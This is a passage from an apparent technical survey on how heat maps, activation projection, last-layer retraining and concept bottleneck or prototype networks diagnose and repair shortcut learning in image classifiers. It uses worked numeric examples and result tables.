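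Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the gel, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel under infected leaves reflected light differently. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers masked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with the penalty. They applied the penalty to gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, rather than to gradients at the pixels.

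| Test images | Original network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

In the last test, the original network was no better than guessing. The repair lowered accuracy on the unaltered images by four points, but some of that lost accuracy had come from the gel. A second network, which used ordinary colour photographs, kept relying partly on the background whatever settings the researchers tried. The repaired hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record, so the second network had less information to use instead of the gel.

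The heat maps showed the fault here, but the biologist supplied the rule about what should count. The researchers also repaired a VGG-16 that had learned to recognise horses by the copyright tag. After the repair, its heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but its accuracy across five classes fell from 78% to 73%.

A cleaner heat map is weak evidence that this kind of repair has worked, because the training rewards the network for producing one. Anders and colleagues note that people can alter a network's heat maps almost at will without changing its predictions, so the penalty may not correct what the network uses. Replacing the background, as in the sugar beet study, is a better check.

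### Removing a direction from the activations

Nobody can draw a mask around a cue such as the overall brightness of an X-ray. Anders and colleagues look for the cue in the activations instead. They compute the cue's concept activation vector v, the direction that separates images with the cue from those without it, and scale it to length 1. They then replace each image's activations a with

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

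where z is the average for images without the cue.

Suppose a layer with two units has activations a = (3, 4), and the cue's direction is v = (1, 0). Then v · a = 3, and subtracting that much of the cue leaves (0, 4). If clean images average 0.5 in this direction, adding that average back gives (0.5, 4). The later layers now receive the same amount of the cue for every image, so they can't use it to tell images apart. This projection doesn't change the network's weights.

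Projection can also damage useful features, as the same example shows. Suppose a useful feature has the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and a clean image contains it at strength 5, so the image's activations are also (3, 4). Projection changes them to (0, 4), which reduces the strength along u to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Useful features stay intact only if they are at right angles to the cue, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

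They tried projection on a VGG-16 that classifies skin lesions. In its training images, coloured plasters appear only beside benign moles, so the network might miss a melanoma next to a plaster. When the researchers added the plaster direction to every image's activations in a late layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection restored it almost completely.

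However, this test uses the same direction to cause the fault and to remove it, so it would probably succeed whatever the direction represented. In the two-unit example, adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) gives (8, 4), and projection turns both (3, 4) and (8, 4) into (0, 4). The researchers therefore made heat maps for three unaltered photographs with plasters. After projection in the late layer, the plasters had less influence and the moles had more. Projection in an earlier layer sometimes reduced the influence of the moles too.

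The repair had more serious side effects in a network that classified faces as male or female. The network had learned to associate shirt collars with men. Removing the collar direction also suppressed the influence of visible ears, which often appeared in the same photographs, and sometimes increased the collar's influence in photographs of women. The repair corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled, but overall accuracy fell because 94% of the answers had been right to begin with.

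*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combines finding a cue, locating it, correcting the network and testing it again into a cycle. Much of the knowledge needed for these steps came from explanations. For example, one network estimated children's ages from hand X-rays partly by the size of the letter "L" that marks the left side. Rescaling the X-rays to make all hands about the same size had made the letter larger for younger children. Pictures of what individual units responded to revealed this, but clustering the heat maps did not.

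To compare repairs, they planted a line of text in skin photographs of one class and later added it to every test image. The table gives accuracy with the text, followed by accuracy on the original test images in brackets:

| Repair | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% (86.9%) | 35.6% (89.5%) | 30.2% (90.8%) |
| Penalty on the marked region | 32.4% (85.4%) | 75.7% (84.8%) | 65.9% (89.8%) |
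| Projection | 19.1% (85.4%) | 34.4% (89.1%) | 29.8% (90.5%) |
| Adding the cue's direction to all classes during retraining | 21.0% (88.9%) | 45.3% (88.9%) | 79.4% (87.3%) |

Projection did not help here. The penalty helped all three networks, although VGG-16 still performed poorly. Adding the direction during retraining worked best for EfficientNet-B0. Its heat maps wrongly suggested that this repair had failed, because the share of relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

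In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested a more selective version that projects only when the cue appears to be present. The cues they added were a black circle in skin photographs, a timestamp in pictures of the gut and extra brightness in chest X-rays. On clean images, ResNet-50 networks were 82%, 83% and 72% accurate, respectively, with ordinary projection and 87%, 97% and 81% accurate with the selective version. On images with the cue, the selective version's accuracy was 60%, 92% and 76%, so the circle still caused many errors.

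The 2025 study also made it easier to label the images that contain a cue. A program estimates the cue's direction from a few examples and ranks the other images by v · a. A person checks the highest-ranked images, and the program then recalculates the direction with the corrected labels. This process found rulers beside moles and pacemakers in X-rays that were missing from the existing labels. The person still has to decide whether an unusual pattern is a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

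### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features too, but its last layer gives them too little weight. They tested this by putting the birds from Waterbirds on a plain grey background. The network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% reached 93.7% on these images. The network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background went from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

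These networks had already trained on ImageNet, where they might have learned to recognise birds before seeing the misleading backgrounds. But networks that had not trained on ImageNet gave similar results. The researchers placed a small picture of a digit, which indicated the label, above a harder picture of the same size. When the digit always matched the label, the networks' worst-group accuracy was zero. A simple classifier could still identify the lower picture from their activations if that picture showed a digit or a piece of clothing. For photographs of cars and trucks, this worked only if the top digit sometimes did not match the label.

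A developer can try to repair the network by freezing every layer except the last and retraining that one on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. Suppose a network scores "ferry" as h + 3w, where h is 1 for a hull and −1 for wheels, and w is 1 for water and −1 for dry ground. A bus on a quay with water behind it scores −1 + 3 = 2, and because the score is positive, the network classifies it as a ferry. In the balanced set, water is as common behind buses as behind ferries, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. Retraining might change the score to 3h, which would give the bus −3 and correct the error.

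Retraining the last layer takes only minutes on one graphics card, even for large ImageNet networks. It requires no heat map or mask, but someone must know the cue in order to assemble the balanced set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also describes this set as a requirement.

The method can't restore a feature that never reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard important features before that layer. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. *Reveal to Revise* suggests that the VGG-16 it tested relied so strongly on the planted text that retraining the network's final part could not teach it another strategy.

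### Repairs that need no explanation

Some training methods focus on the group where the network does worst. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) reduces the loss of the group with the highest loss, whereas ordinary training reduces the average. If 95% of the images have a loss of 0.1 and 5% have a loss of 2, the average is only 0.195, but Group DRO tries to reduce the loss of 2. It requires a group label for every training image. Another method, JTT, trains one network, assumes that the images it gets wrong are mostly unusual cases, and gives those images more weight when training a second network. Neither method uses a heat map, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that such methods still rely on a validation set with many unusual cases to choose their settings, so someone usually has to know the groups.

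Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, tried to avoid group labels altogether. If a network labels both a ferry and a bus on a quay as "ferry", whatever their activations have in common might be the shortcut. Their program collects images that the network did not train on, including ones it probably gets wrong. It then learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix B, and keeps only the part of each activation vector a that lies along them:

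q = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀa

It chooses directions for which q alone leads to the same prediction, right or wrong, while staying close to a. Finally, it retrains the last layer to reduce

λ × (loss on a) / (loss on q)

This rewards a last layer that does well on the full activations, a, but badly on the suspected shortcut, q. If two versions both have a loss of 0.4 on a, but the first has a loss of 0.2 on q and the second has 1.6, the ratios of the loss on a to the loss on q are 2 and 0.25, so training favours the second.

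Zheng and colleagues compared their method with others on Waterbirds, on faces where hair colour is linked to sex, and on chest X-rays grouped by race and sex. All the networks were ResNet-50s. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Waterbirds | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% (93.3%) | 45.6% (95.2%) | 22.0% (90.8%) |
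| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 40.6% (88.6%) | 60.4% (75.2%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.3% (95.0%) | 72.2% (92.9%) | 72.7% (78.7%) |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% (95.0%) | 83.4% (91.4%) | 75.0% (79.0%) |

ShortcutProbe had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison is also unfair to last-layer retraining. The researchers wanted to test repairs without group labels, so they gave it images labelled only by class instead of the group-balanced set it was designed for. On the chest X-rays, every repair lowered average accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so a hospital would have to decide whether the gain for the worst group justified that loss.

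In a separate test, networks had to recognise animals in unfamiliar settings. Those repaired with ShortcutProbe were 90.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for Group DRO and 75.9% for ordinary training. This is good evidence that a repair can work without anyone naming the cue. It is less clear that ShortcutProbe works by finding shortcuts, because it still helped when the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones. ShortcutProbe also doesn't tell developers what the cue was, so they can't correct the images or warn users about it.

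### Does the network switch to another shortcut?

Penalising a network for using one rule doesn't determine which rule it will learn instead. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny colour images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule, but when they penalised the corners, it switched to the top row. The switch required about 1,000 masked images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

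Both rules were valid there, but the replacement could equally be another shortcut. When nobody knows the right rule, Ross and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives by training a series of networks. Each is penalised for relying on the pixels that mattered most to the earlier ones, and an expert picks the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits with grey patches, the second network ignored the patches without any masks, but by the end of the series some networks had begun to use the patches again.

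The *Reveal to Revise* team repaired three faults in a VGG-16 one after another, using the penalty and keeping the earlier penalties in place. The table gives the share of relevance that heat maps assigned to each cue:

| Cues repaired so far | Skin marker | Plaster | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% |
| Skin marker | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Skin marker and plaster | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
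| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% |

Correcting for one cue mostly reduced reliance on the others too, perhaps because they share features, but the skin marker's share rose slightly after the last repair. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. When the researchers pasted the cues onto test images, accuracy was only 0.6 to 3.1 points higher than before the repairs, a much smaller change than the heat maps suggest. The pasted cues may have covered part of the lesion, which would limit the improvement. The table also includes only the three cues the researchers had found, so it would not show whether the network had switched to a fourth cue.

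In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why repairs based on a network's internal features often fail. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, or work on some inputs but not on similar ones. Several features may also seem to explain the same fault, and there is no agreed way to tell which one causes it. Most of their evidence comes from language models, but the projection that removed ears along with shirt collars shows the first problem in a convolutional network.

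They argue that a claim about the cause of a fault should lead to predictions that a test could prove wrong. Before repairing network B, a developer could predict that the repair will make the network label buses on quays correctly, leave its answers for buses on dry ground unchanged, and work equally well in harbours new to the network.

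## Which purpose calls for which method?

A method can suit one aim and be useless for another. A histogram of gradients can show a developer that a training run is failing, but it doesn't help explain why a finished network labels a bus as a ferry. Occlusion can help explain such an error in a single photograph, but it is far too slow to repeat on thousands of images throughout training.

### What each aim demands

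Monitoring means repeating a measurement at many checkpoints, usually with nobody watching. The measurement has to be automatic, take little compute, and give values that are comparable from one checkpoint to the next. Pictures of single units are a poor fit, because a person has to look at them and a pattern can move from one unit to another during training. Monitoring doesn't require an explanation, so AutoTrainer's rule for dead units is useful as long as it triggers when a run is failing and not otherwise.

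Improving a model requires an observation that suggests a design change. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, saw aliasing, which pointed to a smaller stride. Learning that a unit responds to dog faces doesn't suggest any such change. A rough observation is enough, since the designer will retrain the network and measure its error anyway.

Diagnosis is more demanding. Faithfulness matters most, because an unfaithful explanation may lead a hospital to trust a faulty network. The method also has to cover many images, since a fault may affect only a few of them. Finally, it has to make unexpected patterns stand out. In the tests with planted faults, people who hadn't been told about the cue seldom rejected the faulty network.

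| Aim | What to inspect | What the method needs | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor a run | Gradients and activations at each checkpoint | Low cost, no human viewer, comparable values | Count false alarms and the epochs of warning gained over the loss curve |
| Improve a design | Filters and feature maps in the layer that might change | A link to one particular change | Make only that change and retrain |
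| Find an unsuspected fault | Heat maps of many images, sorted into groups | Wide coverage, and a way to make oddities visible | Plant a fault and see whether people find it |
| Confirm a suspected fault | A few images with and without the cue | Faithfulness | Change only the cue and see whether the answer changes |

### What the heat maps cost

Suppose a developer wants heat maps for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. With the grey square at 28 × 28 positions, occlusion takes 784 forward passes per image, or 39.2 million in total. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass per image, or 50,000 of each. If a graphics card manages 1,000 forward passes per second and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the times are roughly:

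| Method | One image | 50,000 images | 50,000 images at 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.8 seconds | 11 hours | 9 days |
| Grad-CAM | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 50 minutes |

Occlusion is therefore fast enough for confirming a suspicion on a few images, but too slow for monitoring. A developer could run Grad-CAM on every image and then use occlusion on 500 suspicious ones, which would take under seven minutes. This would still miss any fault that doesn't show in the Grad-CAM maps.

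People's time soon becomes a bigger constraint than computing time. At five seconds per map, a person would need 69 hours to look through 50,000 maps, so methods such as SpRAy first sort the maps into groups. ConceptEvo takes about an hour per checkpoint, so it suits occasional checks better than constant monitoring.

### Building the concepts into the network

All these methods examine a network that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative is to build a network in which people can read at least one layer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer so that it had exactly one unit for each concept on a list. The first part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the image x, and the second part, f, predicts the label from the concepts alone:

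ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. The researchers trained g and f separately, one after the other, or together. Training them together minimises

L = L_label + λ Σ L_concept

where a higher λ gives more weight to getting the concepts right.

They tested this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the X-rays, the network predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.418 when both parts trained together, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. For the birds, it got 19.9% of the species wrong when both parts trained together and 24.3% when g was trained before f, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

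Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird attributes from an ordinary network by training simple classifiers on its activations. These classifiers were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck's units. If developers know beforehand which concepts experts use, training the network on those concepts seems to work better than looking for them later.

A user can correct an error by overwriting the network's estimate of a concept. Suppose a network scores "ferry" as 4h − 3w, where h is its estimate that the photograph shows a hull and w its estimate that it shows wheels. For a bus on a quay, it estimates 0.9 for the hull and 0.2 for the wheels, which gives 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0, so it answers "ferry". The user notices that the hull estimate is wrong and sets h to 0. The score drops to −0.6, and the answer changes to "bus". This leaves the weights unchanged, so the network may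 make the same mistake on the next photograph.

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment did not test the method with radiologists at work. When the concepts had too little weight in training, correcting them slightly increased the error.

Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background and changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network then got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck networks got 48% to 50% wrong. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to many species, so it appears in front of many backgrounds during training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck reduced the reliance on backgrounds but didn't remove it. For ferries and buses it might not help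 at all. If almost every hull in the training photographs is on water, the unit named "hull" could learn to detect water, and it would still be very accurate on similar photographs.

### Information that leaks past the names

Most bottlenecks pass on a probability for each concept instead of a plain yes or no, and these probabilities can carry information unrelated to the concept's name, which is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. Since the true answer to both concepts was always no, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

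The probabilities differed slightly from one digit to another because they depend on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might get 0.03 and a 0 only 0.001, and the second network can use the difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label y, c is the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ is the probabilities. In the digit example, half the digits are odd, so the yes-or-no concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% means that the probabilities leave at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits must have leaked.

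The digit network had learned its concepts before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so training the two parts separately doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding spare units for missing concepts and removing the correlations between units also failed. Passing on only yes or no helps, but many such answers together can still leak information. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), networks restricted in this way also start out much less accurate and improve slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts.

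*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a strict bottleneck was 47.6% accurate, while a network with another 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%. Correcting the larger network's concepts still improved its answers, but this required an extra term in the loss that rewards the right label once all the concepts have their true values. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of their five most important units for each species, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict networks that started from different random weights.

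This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to stop people from correcting a network. It is less reassuring for diagnosis, because a shortcut such as water could pass through the 500 unnamed units without affecting any concept a user can see. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sees them as a problem with neural networks in general.

Corrections can also do harm if the user makes only some of them. For example, given an image of a ferry in dry dock on a wheeled trailer, the network with the score 4h − 3w might estimate 0.4 for the hull (h) and 0.1 for the wheels (w). The score is 1.3, so the network correctly answers "ferry". If the user notices the wheels and sets w to 1, the score falls to −1.4 and the answer becomes "bus". If the user also sets h to 1, the score rises to 4 − 3 = 1 and the answer is "ferry" again.

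Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied such cases in networks with unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The unnamed units should supply the information that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept should stay in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still do any amount of harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. They also found that the extra term in the loss protects users who correct every concept, but not reliably those who correct only a few. Partial correction is the case that matters in practice, because a radiologist with little time will usually correct only a few concepts. Adding a penalty for any correction that raises the loss along the way made harmful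 corrections much rarer and milder.

### General concepts first, details second

Concept labels take a lot of work to produce, so newer bottlenecks use language models to write the list of concepts and CLIP to match units to them. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one with two levels. One layer uses general concepts to predict a broad class, such as "dog", and another uses more specific concepts to predict the breed. During training, one extra loss term encourages the Grad-CAM maps of both layers to highlight the same part of the image, and another discourages contradictory predictions such as "cat" and "golden retriever".

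The network was 75.5% accurate on ImageNet with few enough connections between concepts and classes for people to read. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 74.4% accurate with a similarly sparse final layer and 76.1% with all its connections. Fifty people rated how well the explanations for 35 images helped them understand the answer. The average was 3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for an earlier network with one level. But the raters could judge only whether an explanation sounded right, not whether the units detected what their names suggested.

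A user can correct this network by changing a wrong broad class and letting the network choose again among the classes within the right one, or by editing the weights. In one example, the network labelled a bell tower as a church because it had detected a bell, so the researchers weakened the connection from "bell" to "church" and strengthened the one to "bell tower". Unlike overwriting a concept, editing the weights changes every later answer, and the network might now label some churches with visible bells as bell towers. Xie and colleagues show such repairs only as examples, and argue that a fair numerical test is hard to design because the choice of correction depends on the user.

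### Filters that respond to one part of an object

A network can also learn readable filters without a list of concepts. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Zhang, Wu and Zhu added a loss that encourages each filter in the top layers to respond to one part of one kind of object. It compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates, one for each position where the part might be. If the strongest activation is at position μ, the template's value at position (i, j) is

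t = τ × max(1 − βd/n, −1)

where d is the number of steps from μ, n is the width of the map, and τ and β are constants. With β = 4 and a map eight positions wide, the value is τ at the peak, half of that one step away, zero two steps away and negative beyond that. The network multiplies the feature map by the template and sets negative results to zero. If a filter responds to a cat's head and also to a leg six steps away, only the response to the head gets through. Another template, negative everywhere, represents images without the part, so the loss also discourages the filter from responding to other animals.

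The researchers measured the effect by checking how often a filter's strongest responses overlapped with the same labelled part, such as the head. For VGG-16, the average rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% in telling one animal from everything else, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% in identifying which of six animals was shown.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, note that a learned part may have no name, such as the joint between two parts. Most filters came to represent heads, and the method assumes one object per image. The researchers left out residual networks because skip connections mix the patterns of different filters. They also don't describe a way for users to correct an error. Someone could set a filter to zero and run the network again, but this is cruder than specifying that there is no hull. The loss wouldn't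 exclude a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because the tag is a compact pattern found in only one class, though a filter devoted to the tag should be easy to recognise.

### Comparing an image with remembered examples

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, classifies an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are patches from the training images. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new image and calculates the similarity

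s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two patches' activations and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.001 gives a similarity of 6.8, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a typical head of that species and the wing 4.4 to a typical wing.

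During training, the network first learns its filters and ten prototypes per class. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that people can see what it compares new images with. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer. Across six architectures, accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above.

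A user who disagrees with a prototype can delete it. Chen and colleagues automatically delete prototypes whose most similar training patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. But in a network that tells ferries from buses, this rule would keep a prototype of water, because nearly all the water in the training photographs is around ferries, so a person would have to notice it.

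The similarity also has a problem equivalent to leakage, because a user can see which patches matter, as with a heat map, but not which property, such as shape or colour, the network matched.

### Should high-stakes decisions rely only on readable networks?

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's developers, argued in a 2019 article that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that fully matched a network's calculations would be as complicated as the network, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and nobody knows in advance which. She also rejected the common assumption that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Chen and colleagues similarly object that heat maps and activation maximisation don't show how a network reaches its decision, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes are part of the calculation.

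The work on leakage weakens this argument, because a readable final step can still depend on units with misleading names. In the digit example, anyone could inspect the calculation from the two concepts to the answer, but they would have concluded that being a 4 or a 5 mattered in images that contained neither. The filters that compute the concepts are also still as hard to read as before. Espinosa Zarlenga's result also shows how much accuracy a strict bottleneck can lose when its list of concepts is incomplete, which in medicine would mean more wrong diagnoses.

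An explanation made after training can also be useful without being complete. A developer who only needs to know whether network B relies on water can get a reliable answer by editing the water in a few photographs. Rudin's argument is most convincing where experts already agree on the relevant concepts, as they do for arthritis of the knee. On that task, the bottleneck model was as accurate as the ordinary network, and doctors could correct the concepts it predicted.

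Lee and colleagues apply the same standards to both approaches. They argue that interpretation can serve as evaluation, alongside accuracy tests, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate concept bottlenecks as falsifiable, since a user can change a concept and see whether the answer changes as expected, but consider their reproducibility uncertain and say they don't meet the standard for prediction. The other three kinds of method they rate, including sparse autoencoders, also fail at least one standard. In support of bottlenecks, they cite evidence that arthritis grading improved after experts edited the concepts, although Koh and colleagues had only simulated those edits with existing labels.
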